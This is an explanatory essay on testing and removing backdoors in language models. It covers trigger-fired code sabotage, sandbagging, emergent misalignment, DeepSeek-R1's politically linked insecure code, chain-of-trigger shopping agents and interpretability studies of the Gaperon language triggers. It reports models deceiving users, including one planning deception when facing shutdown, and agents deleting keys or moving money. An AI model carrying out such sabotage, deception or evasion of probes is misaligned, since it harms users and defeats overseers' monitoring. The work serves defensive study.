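Pi runs commands in much the same way as Claude Code, while Codex CLI requires a different form. When the models issued the harmful command, they reproduced it almost perfectly, but in Codex CLI they often failed to issue it. A model with capable execution would have worked out how to run a command in the new software, as it must for any ordinary task. Both models are small enough to run on ordinary hardware, so their failure is weak evidence of what a much larger model would do.

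### Comparison with an open request

A model may succeed at simple sabotage while performing far below its full ability. Research on sandbagging offers a way to measure this shortfall. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studies models that perform well only under some condition, including one that writes correct code only when the prompt contains a password. It defines the gap as the difference between a model's honest score, called the topline, and its score while holding back, called the suppressed level.

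For sabotage, the topline is how well the model does when someone openly asks for it. Let $h$ be the share of tasks on which the model produces a working program with an exploitable flaw that passes review. The tester measures it with the trigger, in normal use, and after an open request without the trigger, and calculates

$$
E = \frac{h_{\text{trigger}} - h_{\text{normal}}}{h_{\text{open}} - h_{\text{normal}}}.
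$$

Suppose the model succeeds on 60% of tasks when asked openly and on 4% in normal use, where its flaws are accidental. If it succeeds on 54% with the trigger, $E$ is 50/56, or 0.89, and the switch brings out nearly all of the skill that the tester could find. If it succeeds on only 12%, $E$ is 0.14. The tester should also report $h_{\text{trigger}}$, because a model that programs poorly can have an $E$ close to 1 and still do little damage. If the switch often fails to fire, $h_{\text{trigger}}$ should cover only the runs in which it fired.

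The open request is the hardest part to get right because a model may refuse it. The tester can present the task as an authorised security exercise, try several wordings and keep the best result. A low score could also mean that the model is holding back without refusing, or that the fine-tuning that installed the switch damaged its skill. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) raises the same difficulty for sandbagging, where a low score may mean that the model has lost an ability rather than hidden it. If the tester can get the model from before the fine-tuning, running the open request on it helps to distinguish holding back from lost skill.

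A method that draws out one model's skill may not work on another. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may give up their abilities more easily than models that hold back because of their own goals or reasoning. The best score a model gets when asked openly is therefore a minimum estimate of its skill. If that score understates the skill, $E$ comes out too high, and a value well above 1 means the tester has not yet found a good way to ask.

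### Harmful answers that were never in the training data

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues of "sleeper agents", models whose harmful behaviour appeared only in response to specific triggers and survived later safety training. According to the survey, such training can teach a model to hide a backdoor better instead of removing it.

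In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues adapted 6,000 coding tasks from that study. Every training answer consisted only of code with a security hole, with no warning to the user. After fine-tuning on these tasks, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar unseen tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Betley and colleagues call this spread from a narrow task to general misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

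In his talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), co-author Owain Evans explained that the team also trained a version of the model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. Its misaligned answers to other questions also appeared only with the trigger. The *Nature* paper gives no rates for this version. In the team's first report, from February 2025, the model acted aligned about 99.9% of the time without the trigger. With the trigger, it gave misaligned answers more often than the ordinary insecure-code model, which did so 20% of the time.

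When a user asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, the version of the model without a trigger replied that AIs should enslave humans. It suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a killer, and that a bored user experiment with expired medicines. Nothing in the training data resembled these answers. So a trigger installed through training on code can release harmful behaviour in conversation, which looks like success on unfamiliar tasks.

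It is weak evidence of skill, though, because suggesting a hired killer takes no more ability than suggesting a marriage counsellor. The researchers had GPT-4o rate how harmful each answer was and filtered out incoherent ones, but nobody measured whether an answer would have led a user to harm. Betley and colleagues say their tests may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practice, and they describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. The behaviour was also unreliable. Evans notes that the same model sometimes gives normal answers to the same questions and mostly refuses openly harmful requests.

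Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen model that had received no training as an assistant. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model sometimes included a command for deleting a computer's files in a list of otherwise harmless policies. It had reproduced a pattern from its coding examples in a conversation where the command could do nothing. The researchers left such answers out of their count of emergent misalignment because the answers looked too much like the training data.

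In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that became misaligned through trivia questions averaged 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 for choosing harmful options, while models that became misaligned through code averaged 0.19. Writing a security hole takes more technical skill than giving a bad answer to a trivia question, so if the breadth came from skill at harm, we would expect the code models to score higher. The results fit a change of manner better than a gain in skill.

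There is also some evidence that the execution is capable. Emergent misalignment increases with ability, from nearly absent in weaker models to about 50% in GPT-4.1. But this shows that stronger models generalise more widely from their training, not that their harmful answers work better. Evans also describes early results with a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. After fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, the model learned that it faced shutdown. It responded with a command that might not have shut it down, and its reasoning described a plan to deceive the user. The model adapted to a new situation, as capable execution would require. However, Evans gives no rate for this behaviour in the talk and reports no test of whether the deception would have succeeded.

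### Sabotage and degraded work

A trigger that only makes the model a worse programmer will also produce insecure code. A tester can tell such degraded work from skilled sabotage by looking for several differences:

| | Skilled sabotage | Degraded work |
|---|---|---|
| The function the user asked for | Works | Fails more often |
| Speed, readability and other qualities | Stay the same | Tend to get worse |
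| The flaws | Give an attacker something useful | Include many that help nobody |
| After a reviewer finds a flaw | A less obvious one replaces it | The model repairs it or makes similar mistakes |

The comparison needs a baseline because ordinary model-written code is often insecure. *The Language of Security* (2026), a study of how the wording of a request affects the security of the code, cites earlier work that found weaknesses in nearly 40% of code from GitHub Copilot. A tester who examines only triggered programs will find many flaws unrelated to the trigger.

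Consistency is another clue. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into bias, which is the part that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance, which is the part that changes:

$$
\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.
$$

On coding tasks, each program is scored by which of its tests it passes. If a program passes a test with probability $p$, its expected error on that test is $1-p$, which is the sum of a squared bias of $(1-p)^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$.

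Suppose a saboteur model and a degraded model both write programs that face ten security tests, and both fail one test per program on average. The saboteur always fails the access control test and passes the other nine. Its total error is 1, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The degraded model fails each test 10% of the time. Its total error is also 1, but the squared bias is only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and the variance is 10 × 0.09 = 0.9, so its error-incoherence is 0.9.

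This measure can mislead in both directions. A model that has never learned how access control works will also fail that test every time, without intending any sabotage. And a flexible saboteur might choose a different flaw for each program, which would look like random error. To catch a flexible saboteur, the tester can score whether each program is exploitable, regardless of which flaw makes it so. All of the saboteur's programs would then be exploitable, compared with about 65% of the degraded model's if its failures are independent.

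Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning or took more actions. Failures in a long task after the trigger may therefore look random even if the model set out to do harm, so short tasks give clearer evidence. They also took at least 30 samples of most questions, because a few runs cannot show whether a flaw recurs.

### The DeepSeek-R1 tests

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) shows how hard it is to make this distinction in a released model. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It combined 50 coding tasks from ten areas of security with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, that were irrelevant to the tasks. It sent each combination five times, or 30,250 prompts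 in total. Another model scored the security of each answer. On 85 answers that a person had also scored, that model was 91% accurate at judging which code was vulnerable.

With no description, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. The rise is 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, though it published its list of descriptions and an outline of its method.

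The Tibet result is less certain than it looks. Each description had 250 answers, and if the baseline did too, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7.4 points, only just below the observed rise. Repeating each task five times would widen that margin, while using the same tasks in both conditions would narrow it. With 120 descriptions compared against the baseline, about six would cross the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance alone.

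The comparison with the baseline also mixes two changes, because the Tibet prompt mentions an industrial control system as well as Tibet. In September 2025, Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gave CrowdStrike's figure for industrial control systems in general as 22.8%. The Tibet figure is only 4.4 points higher, well within the margin of error. The same article gives 42.1% for industrial control systems run by the Islamic State, which is about 19 points above the general figure and unlikely to be due to chance. Some descriptions probably affect R1's code, but the Tibet figure alone is weak evidence of that.

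CrowdStrike's examples look more like degraded work than targeted harm. When asked to write PHP payment code for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the program, handled user data insecurely and produced invalid code. A hard-coded secret mostly helps someone who can already read the code, and it is among the first things a reviewer looks for. Invalid code would be an even odder choice for a saboteur, because it gives an attacker nothing to exploit and the user notices immediately that it doesn't run. R1 also claimed that the code followed PayPal's best practices. This could be an attempt to reassure the victim, but models often describe their own work favorably, so a tester would need to know how often R1 does so without the trigger.

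A second example is harder to dismiss. CrowdStrike asked R1 for a website using a prompt that contained several of the triggers, including a reference to Uyghurs. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but it didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the page and see users' data. Severe flaws appeared every time CrowdStrike repeated the request, while a similar site for a football fan club had milder ones. One would expect sabotage to produce working code with a serious, recurring hole. But anyone who opened the administrator's page would notice this hole, and leaving out a component is a common mistake in a large task. R1 stored passwords insecurely in 35% of the versions, so it did that part properly in most of them.

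Opinions differ on the cause. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, presented the findings as part of a combined threat of foreign influence and cyber espionage. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* summarises three explanations from a *Washington Post* report. R1 might sabotage the code under government directives, it might have learned from worse code associated with some regions, or it might infer, without being told, that a rebellious region should get flawed code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to decide, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suspects that political training gave the names of certain groups negative associations that then affected the code, which would be a case of emergent misalignment.

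Openly asking R1 for insecure code would help to choose between these explanations. If R1 can write subtle, working security holes when asked, but produces exposed secrets and syntax errors when a prompt mentions Tibet, then the trigger does not make R1 use that skill. If the triggered flaws are as subtle and effective as the requested ones, sabotage becomes much more plausible. CrowdStrike did not report this comparison, or what R1 does after a reviewer rejects its code.

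R1's refusals were more formulaic. It declined 45% of requests to write programs for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In some of these cases, it planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then refused in a single stock sentence. R1 had evidently worked out how to do the task, but its response was as fixed as a logic bomb's.

### One trigger or a trigger for every step

Harm that takes several steps shows the execution more clearly, because the agent has to keep going after the trigger fires. An agent with free execution needs only one trigger and plans the remaining steps itself. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead built an agent that needs a separate cue for each step, with the cues in the right order. The agent works in a simulated online shop, where it takes three steps to reach its harmful goal of buying the most expensive item rather than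 the one the user wanted.

On average, the four text-based agents took the harmful actions 97% to 100% of the time with the full chain of cues and at most about 1% of the time with only part of it. When a cue was missing, Llama 3.1 8B went back to harmless behaviour in 88% of cases, and the others did so in at least 99%.

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the agents did their ordinary shopping when the shop malfunctioned. They compared each backdoored agent with one fine-tuned only on clean examples, and scored the share of tasks completed:

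| Agent | Training | Normal shop | First response missing | Some responses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | Clean | 56% | 59% | 39% |
| | Backdoored | 68% | 61% | 47% |
| AgentEvol-7B | Clean | 78% | 55% | 55% |
| | Backdoored | 80% | 78% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 6% | 0% | 4% |
| | Backdoored | 3% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean | 18% | 22% | 8% |
| | Backdoored | 10% | 10% | 7% |

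The paper's main finding, that the backdoor makes agents more robust, holds for AgentLM and AgentEvol, which had already been trained in this shopping environment. Llama and Qwen3 did no better with the backdoor than with clean training, and usually did worse.

Even AgentLM and AgentEvol are robust only on the harmless task. An agent that copes with a missing response while shopping for its user will give up the harmful purchase as soon as a cue is missing. An agent with free execution would look for another way to reach the expensive item. A success rate near 100% on the full chain cannot show this difference, because the chain supplies a cue for every step and the agent meets no obstacles.

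A tester can check whether the execution is capable by letting the first cue appear and then changing the shop, for example by renaming its products or moving the expensive item to another page. Qiu and colleagues' agents should stop because the next cue would be gone, while an agent with free execution should still find the item. A defender can interrupt a chain of cues by removing any one of the later cues, but has to stop a freely executing agent's actions directly once its trigger has fired.

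## Locating the switch and the skill inside the model

The tests so far all examine a model from the outside. Someone with the model's parameters can also look inside it for the parts that recognise the trigger and the parts that carry out the harm. If the two are separate, a developer may be able to disable the switch without making the model worse at its ordinary work. Three 2026 studies by researchers at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, give the most detailed picture. The researchers traced a harmless trigger that makes a language model change from English to French or German.

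### The Gaperon models

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained open French and English models with roughly 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed in 25,600 English passages that change to French after the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and another 25,600 that change to German after a different Latin phrase. Each model saw each passage only once. On 1,000 new English documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the middle one and 99.3% in the largest. The German trigger worked almost as often.

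A language switch is a convenient stand-in for a harmful backdoor. Researchers can study it without building a dangerous model, and they can measure it by comparing the scores the model gives to French and English words, whereas sabotage has no equally simple score.

Gaperon is a transformer, like most language models. For each token in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which has 4,096 numbers per token in the 8-billion-parameter version. This version has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and each layer updates the numbers by adding to them. A layer consists mainly of 32 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a small neural network that then processes each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final token into a score for every possible next token. The final token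 is a natural place to look for a switch because only that position can draw on the whole text.

### Where the model recognises the trigger

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, searched all three models using activation patching, which transplants part of a model's internal activity from one run into another. It takes three runs:

1. The model reads an English passage followed by the real trigger, and the researchers save its internal activity.
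2. The model reads the same passage followed by a fake trigger, made of other Latin words that split into the same number of tokens. It continues in English.
3. The researchers repeat the second run but replace the activity of one component with the saved activity from the first.

If the third run makes French more likely, the component carried information about the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues score each component by

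$$
\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, component replaced}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger}),
$$

where $y$ is the first token of the passage's French continuation. A $\Delta$ of about 0.7 means that the replacement doubled the probability of that token.

Patching whole layers showed that information about the trigger gathered at the trigger's last token by 7.5% to 25% of the way through the model. In the largest model, this happened in layers 4 to 7. The smallest model was an exception for German, where the information first appeared partway through the trigger and reached the last token only around layer 12, well past the middle of the model.

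Early recognition of the trigger does not show that the switch is fixed, because later layers could combine the trigger's signal with information about stakes or monitoring before the model acts. A tester would still need the four-cell test. Patching could help explain the result by showing whether the trigger's signal changes when the opportunity changes.

Lasnier and colleagues then patched attention heads one at a time and ranked them by $\Delta$. They did the same without any trigger, by moving activity from a run on a French passage into a run on an English one. This identified the heads that carry the output language in ordinary text. To compare the two rankings, they took the top ten heads from each and calculated the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either:

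$$
J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{X}{20 - X},
$$

where $X$ is the number of shared heads. The denominator is 20 − $X$ because adding two sets of ten counts the shared heads twice. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the German trigger and ordinary German shared six heads, so $J$ = 6/14, or 0.43. The French trigger and ordinary French shared five, so $J$ = 5/15, or 0.33. Across all three models the index ran from 0.18 to 0.43, which means that between three and six of the top ten heads were the same.

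Chance would produce almost no overlap. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average, for an index of about 0.005. This calculation assumes that every head is equally likely to make the list, which overstates how unlikely the overlap is, because the important heads cluster in the upper layers. But even if both sets came entirely from the top third of the model, the expected index would be only about 0.015. Comparing the trigger heads with the heads for some unrelated task would be a stricter test, since a few heads may affect almost anything the model writes.

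Two other results suggest that the trigger uses mechanisms the models already had. Many of the same heads carried the output language for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger in these models, so the heads are not a by-product of the poisoning. The head that overlapped most strongly in each model also produced similar output whether the trigger or ordinary text determined the language. The similarity was 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model (0.13), on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

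A head can carry information about the switch without being necessary for it. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the models became noticeably worse at predicting German continuations, both with the trigger and without it. The two larger models' performance on French hardly changed. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several ways to produce French.

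### From the trigger to the first French word

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail and divides its path into three phases. During composition, the model assembles the trigger from its pieces. During propagation, the signal travels through the middle layers. During readout, the last layer turns the signal into French.

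The three Latin words split into nine tokens. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from these tokens into the last one. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%, so a defender cannot disable the trigger by turning off a single head.

The trigger depends heavily on the order of tokens within each word but much less on the order of the words. It worked 98.9% of the time with the words in their original order and about 96% of the time in four of the five other orders. Only complete reversal did much worse, at 69.8%. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled all nine tokens across the word boundaries, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts. This suggests that early heads build each word separately and then add the results, and a sum does not depend on order. This mechanism would also help explain why phrases other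 than the one the planter chose can activate a planted trigger, as the tests of trigger width found for other backdoors.

**Propagation.** The signal stays at the last token from layer 8 to layer 30. To test whether the model depends on it there, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the activity at that position, one layer at a time, with activity from a run with a corrupted trigger. Every replacement removed all or nearly all of the preference for French. In the last few layers this is almost inevitable, because the model predicts its next word from that position. The result is more informative in the middle layers, where later attention heads could in principle have retrieved the trigger again from the earlier tokens but evidently did not.

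The signal was hard to detect in the intermediate layers. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate from the residual stream whether the text is French or English. Each probe was trained on 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes correctly classified ordinary French at every layer. On triggered prompts, their estimated probability of French was near zero through most of the middle and later layers and returned to nearly 1 only at the very end. A defender monitoring the middle layers for French would have missed it, even though the model was about to write in French.

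Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the direction that separates French from English. Their own check gives this limited support, because the directions they calculated from different sentence pairs disagreed from layer 6 onward. The layers where the signal is hidden therefore have no stable direction for it to be at right angles to. The probes' failure also has a simpler explanation. They learned from complete French sentences, so they may detect the language the model is reading, while a triggered prompt is still English and Latin and carries information about what to write next.

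**Readout.** To measure how much each component contributes, Kulumba and colleagues used the difference between the average scores of a set of French tokens and a set of English ones. They report the share of this difference that a patch restores:

$$
\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%.
$$

The median difference was about +5.5 in favour of French with the trigger intact, and about −0.9 with random noise in its place. Restoring only the MLP in the last layer recovered about 62% of the gap, which would raise the difference to about +3.1 at those medians. The attention heads in layer 17 made the next largest contribution, 22%, but it varied widely between prompts, and disabling those heads did not reliably stop the switch.

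The method of corruption affects some of these numbers. Random noise turned the output into repeated characters or fragments of code in six of the ten cases the researchers read, so they repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. The figures for the later layers changed by only about 3 points, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. The finding that the last layer has a large share is therefore reliable, but the exact layer at which composition begins remains uncertain.

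### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

A component that responds to the trigger could be part of the switch, or it could be a side effect of it. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, separated the two in the smaller Gaperon models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes the model's activity at any moment as a sum of a few of them:

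$$
\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j.
$$

Here $\hat{x}$ approximates the activity, $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, and $h_j$ is how strongly that feature is active. At any one token, $h_j$ is zero for nearly all features. Researchers hope that a single feature will stand for something recognisable, such as the presence of the trigger.

They gave each feature three tests. For detection, they checked whether it was active on the last token of the trigger and silent on ordinary documents and requests for translation. The translation requests matter because a feature for "write French next" would otherwise look like a trigger detector. They scored detection by F1, which combines precision (the share of a feature's activations that fall on the trigger) with recall (the share of triggers that activate it):

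$$
F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.
$$

For steering, the researchers added the feature's direction to the model's activity on 100 English prompts without a trigger and counted how often the model continued in the target language. For ablation, they zeroed up to ten of the best detecting features on triggered prompts and measured how far the rate of switching fell.

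These are the best results from each part of layer 15, about halfway through the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Trigger | Location of the features | Detection (F1) | Steering | Fall after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **French** | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| **German** | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
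| | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

The residual stream, attention and MLP all contain features that detect the trigger perfectly, but only those in the residual stream control the behaviour. An auditor could use any of these features as an alarm. Deleting the attention or MLP features to remove the backdoor would leave it almost intact and disable any alarm that relied on them.

For the German trigger, removing residual features stopped the switch to German, but adding them never caused it. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model has seen too little German for a single direction to bring it out, but another of their experiments counts against this. They trained some sparse autoencoders on text with the triggers removed, and a German feature in one of these made the model continue in German on 93% of prompts. A single direction can therefore be enough, but the features that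 respond to the German trigger are not the ones that make the model produce German.

In one of the sparse autoencoders at layer 15, the same feature was the best detector of both triggers. That feature alone cannot determine which language the model should use, so that information must be somewhere else. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two triggers shared good detectors at 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared, while in the smallest model they shared none.

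Features near the end of the model are misleading in another way. They only reflect a switch to French that earlier layers have already made, but they can appear to cause it. At layer 31, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its activations fell on a trigger, which gives an F1 of 0.32. It mostly promoted common French words. A standard gradient-based estimate of influence ranked this feature and two others among the most important. Yet steering with any of them produced French on at most 3% of prompts, and removing all three slightly raised the rate of switching, from 71% to 77%.

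The method's reliability depends on the particular sparse autoencoder, and the table shows the best of several attempts. The French feature that steered 89% of prompts came from a dictionary of 32,768 features. With a dictionary four times as large, the best steering rate was 4%, although ablation still reduced switching by 61 points. Dictionaries that used more features at a time failed for a different reason. Passing the residual stream through them stopped the switch to French even with no feature removed. A failed intervention may therefore be due to a poor dictionary, and a tester who doesn't check an unedited reconstruction could credit feature removal for a change that the reconstruction caused.

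Training the dictionary without the triggers is closer to a real audit, where the auditor doesn't know the trigger. This produced the German feature and a French one that steered 91% of prompts. But these dictionaries also disrupted the triggered behaviour when they reconstructed the model's activity, so Antoun and colleagues could not use them to test whether the features belonged to the backdoor. An auditor in this position could find the skill without finding what triggers it.

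### Do the three studies agree?

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over the model's ordinary language machinery, while Kulumba and colleagues find a signal that ordinary language probes do not detect. Both can be true if they apply at different depths. The heads that the French trigger shares most clearly with ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, close to the output. In earlier layers, the signal can have a different form, but it must eventually join the ordinary route because the model has only one way to turn internal activity into words.

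The studies' findings on the importance of attention heads are harder to reconcile. Kulumba and colleagues found no component between layers 8 and 30 that consistently helped to produce French, apart from an unstable contribution from layer 17, yet the shared heads are in this range. The studies probably differ because Lasnier and colleagues ranked heads only against each other, and a head can rank near the top while contributing little to the total. They did not rank MLPs, and the MLP in the last layer contributes most of that total. This would also explain why disabling the shared heads hardly affected French.

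The evidence that triggered and ordinary French end in the same components is therefore strong for the attention heads but weaker for the last MLP, which matters more. Patching that MLP between ordinary French and English passages would test directly whether it contributes a similar share.

The work on sparse autoencoders fits this picture well. If the signal passes through the middle layers without any of them adding to it, features in the output of layer 15's attention heads or MLP should have little effect, however well they detect the trigger. The residual stream carries the signal forward, so a change there can stop it. But the three studies share most of their authors and all of their models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

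Gaperon's switch consists of the early recognition of the trigger and the signal that carries it through the middle layers. The skill is the ability to write French or German, which the model also uses when no trigger is present. The two can be separated to some extent. Adding a single direction can activate the skill without the trigger, and some features respond to the trigger without affecting what the model does. Recognition can also remain after a defence has removed the harmful action, so a feature that still responds to the trigger does not show that the backdoor still works.

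### How far this reaches to harmful backdoors

Writing in French requires no plan. The model only has to make a French word the likely next word, and after a few French words, the preceding text makes more French likely. Most of the patching measurements cover only that first step. A coding assistant that sabotages a login page, however, has to make many connected choices over hundreds of tokens. It may have to carry the trigger signal forward throughout, and the Gaperon studies cannot show how.

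Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors take over existing mechanisms in the same way or need their own. Several studies of other models bear on this question, though none traces a complete path.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* looked for features shared by several backdoors planted in Qwen3-8B, including one that made the model comply with dangerous requests and one that made it give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country. The researchers compared the model before and after poisoning on the same triggered prompts and picked out the sparse autoencoder features that had changed most. Five of these appeared in at least two of the three backdoors they started from. They then tested these five on other backdoors, including the unsafe-advice one. Suppressing one feature reduced the unsafe advice by 81%, but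 amplifying it on clean prompts never produced any. Amplifying another feature produced unsafe advice on 78% of clean prompts, but suppressing it reduced the unsafe advice by only 14%.

This harmful backdoor shows the same gap between stopping a behaviour and causing it as the German trigger did. The result also suggests that different harmful backdoors share some mechanisms. However, a safety classifier rated the advice, and it may label incoherent answers as safe, so some of the reduction could come from general damage to the model.

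Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones or mislabel news articles when a trigger appeared. They then searched for the smallest set of neurons, the individual units inside the heads and MLPs, whose removal would stop each backdoor. Removing 0.08% to 0.42% of the neurons cut attack success rates from at least 86% to between 0% and 15% on data like the training data. No score on three general benchmarks fell by more than 3.3 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that backdoors depend on small, specialised circuits that are separate from the model's general abilities.

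But when Yu and colleagues looked for a set of neurons that could run the refusal backdoor alone, they found a much larger one, about 1.7% of the neurons in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen. By their figures, nearly all of those neurons were also part of the model that remained after they removed the backdoor. So the backdoor may need a few specialised neurons but share most of the neurons it uses with the rest of the model. We would expect this if fine-tuning adds a small switch to skills the model already has, and it is compatible with the Gaperon results. Gaperon's triggers date from its original training, whereas Yu and colleagues added theirs later by fine-tuning, which may leave a more compact trace.

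The location of a switch can also change with further training, so a location found in one version of a model may be wrong for a later one. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports a poisoned model in which disrupting the attention heads in layer 5 lowered the attack success rate by 97.0% on average. After the researchers trained a second, known backdoor into the model, the same disruption lowered it by only 22.1%, while the effect of disrupting layer 4 rose from 28.4% to 92.8%.

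The closest match to the coding assistant is a very small model, with 360 million parameters, from Kumar (2026), *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. Kumar trained it to write database queries that an attacker could hijack when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe queries when it gave 2023. Kumar then trained sparse autoencoders on the difference between the model's activity before and after fine-tuning. In most conditions, the best feature responded to only 25% of prompts with the trigger and to none without it.

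That low figure comes from the scoring rule. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125, but 500 prompts contained the trigger, so no feature could have detected more than a quarter of them. This one may therefore be a better detector than its score suggests. It could also be responding only to the year. Kumar tested only detection and did no steering or ablation, and the Gaperon results show that even a perfect detector may have little to do with the behaviour.

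A tester could combine the two lines of work on the assistant that reacts to the name Larkspur. They would first patch activity from a request that mentions Larkspur into one that mentions another product. They would then patch activity from an explicit request for insecure code into an ordinary request, as Lasnier and colleagues did with French and English passages. If the same heads, MLPs and features mattered in both experiments, the trigger would probably be activating the model's general knowledge of security flaws. If there was little overlap, the assistant might be repeating a memorised pattern.

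The measurement would need a point in the program where safe and unsafe code diverge. In a database query, for example, the model must either leave a placeholder for the user's input or paste the input directly into the command. The tester could compare the scores of the tokens that begin each version, which would show where the model chooses that particular flaw. To learn how the model adapts after a reviewer rejects the flaw, the tester would have to repeat the measurement at each new choice, including choices the model makes while reasoning, before it writes any code.

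Dubiński and colleagues cite the Gaperon overlap as one possible reason triggered behaviour is hard to remove. If a backdoor relies on heads that the model needs for ordinary work, disabling them will damage that work too. Kulumba and colleagues met this problem even with a harmless trigger, since corrupting its last token stopped the switch but could also turn the model's output into nonsense.

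## Removing the switch while leaving the skill

A developer who finds a backdoor in a coding assistant will usually want to remove the switch and keep the skill, because the same knowledge makes the assistant both dangerous and useful. In a 2024 example from Anthropic, a backdoored model had to complete a function that saves a user's message to a database. The safe and vulnerable versions look almost the same, but the vulnerable one lets an attacker run a command hidden in the message. An assistant that could not tell them apart would sometimes write the vulnerable version by accident, and would miss it when reviewing other people's code. The overlap between useful and dangerous skills is even clearer in agents, since deleting a file or transferring money is harmful only when the user did not ask for it.

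A developer who knows the trigger can train the model to ignore it, but developers usually do not know it. One proposed solution is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then remove that backdoor, hoping the hidden one disappears too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents built from Qwen3-8B.

### Removing a known backdoor to reach a hidden one

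The agents used software tools to carry out everyday, office and banking tasks in a simulation. The trigger was a city named in the agent's instructions (such as Reykjavik), a range of internet addresses, the language of the user's request or a formal style of writing. The seven harmful responses included deleting a folder of login keys, emailing an outsider and transferring money. The procedure had three steps:

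1. Fine-tune the agent so that one trigger leads to one harmful action. This is the "hidden" backdoor.
2. Fine-tune it again to install a known backdoor, with a different trigger and a different action.
3. Fine-tune it once more so that the known trigger no longer leads to the harmful action.

In the training examples, the agent also announced the trigger before acting, with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" This allowed Huang and colleagues to count how often the agent recognised a trigger separately from how often it acted. They sorted the hidden backdoors by what happened after step 2, before any removal:

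| Outcome | What the hidden backdoor's trigger does after step 2 | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| **Erased** | Sets off its old action less than 5% of the time | 56 |
| **Rerouted** | Sets off its old action at most 5% of the time, but the agent still announces it at least half the time | 19 |
| **Persistent** | Sets off its old action at least half the time | 15 |
| **Partial** | Anything in between | 10 |
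| **No result** | The known backdoor failed to install | 15 |

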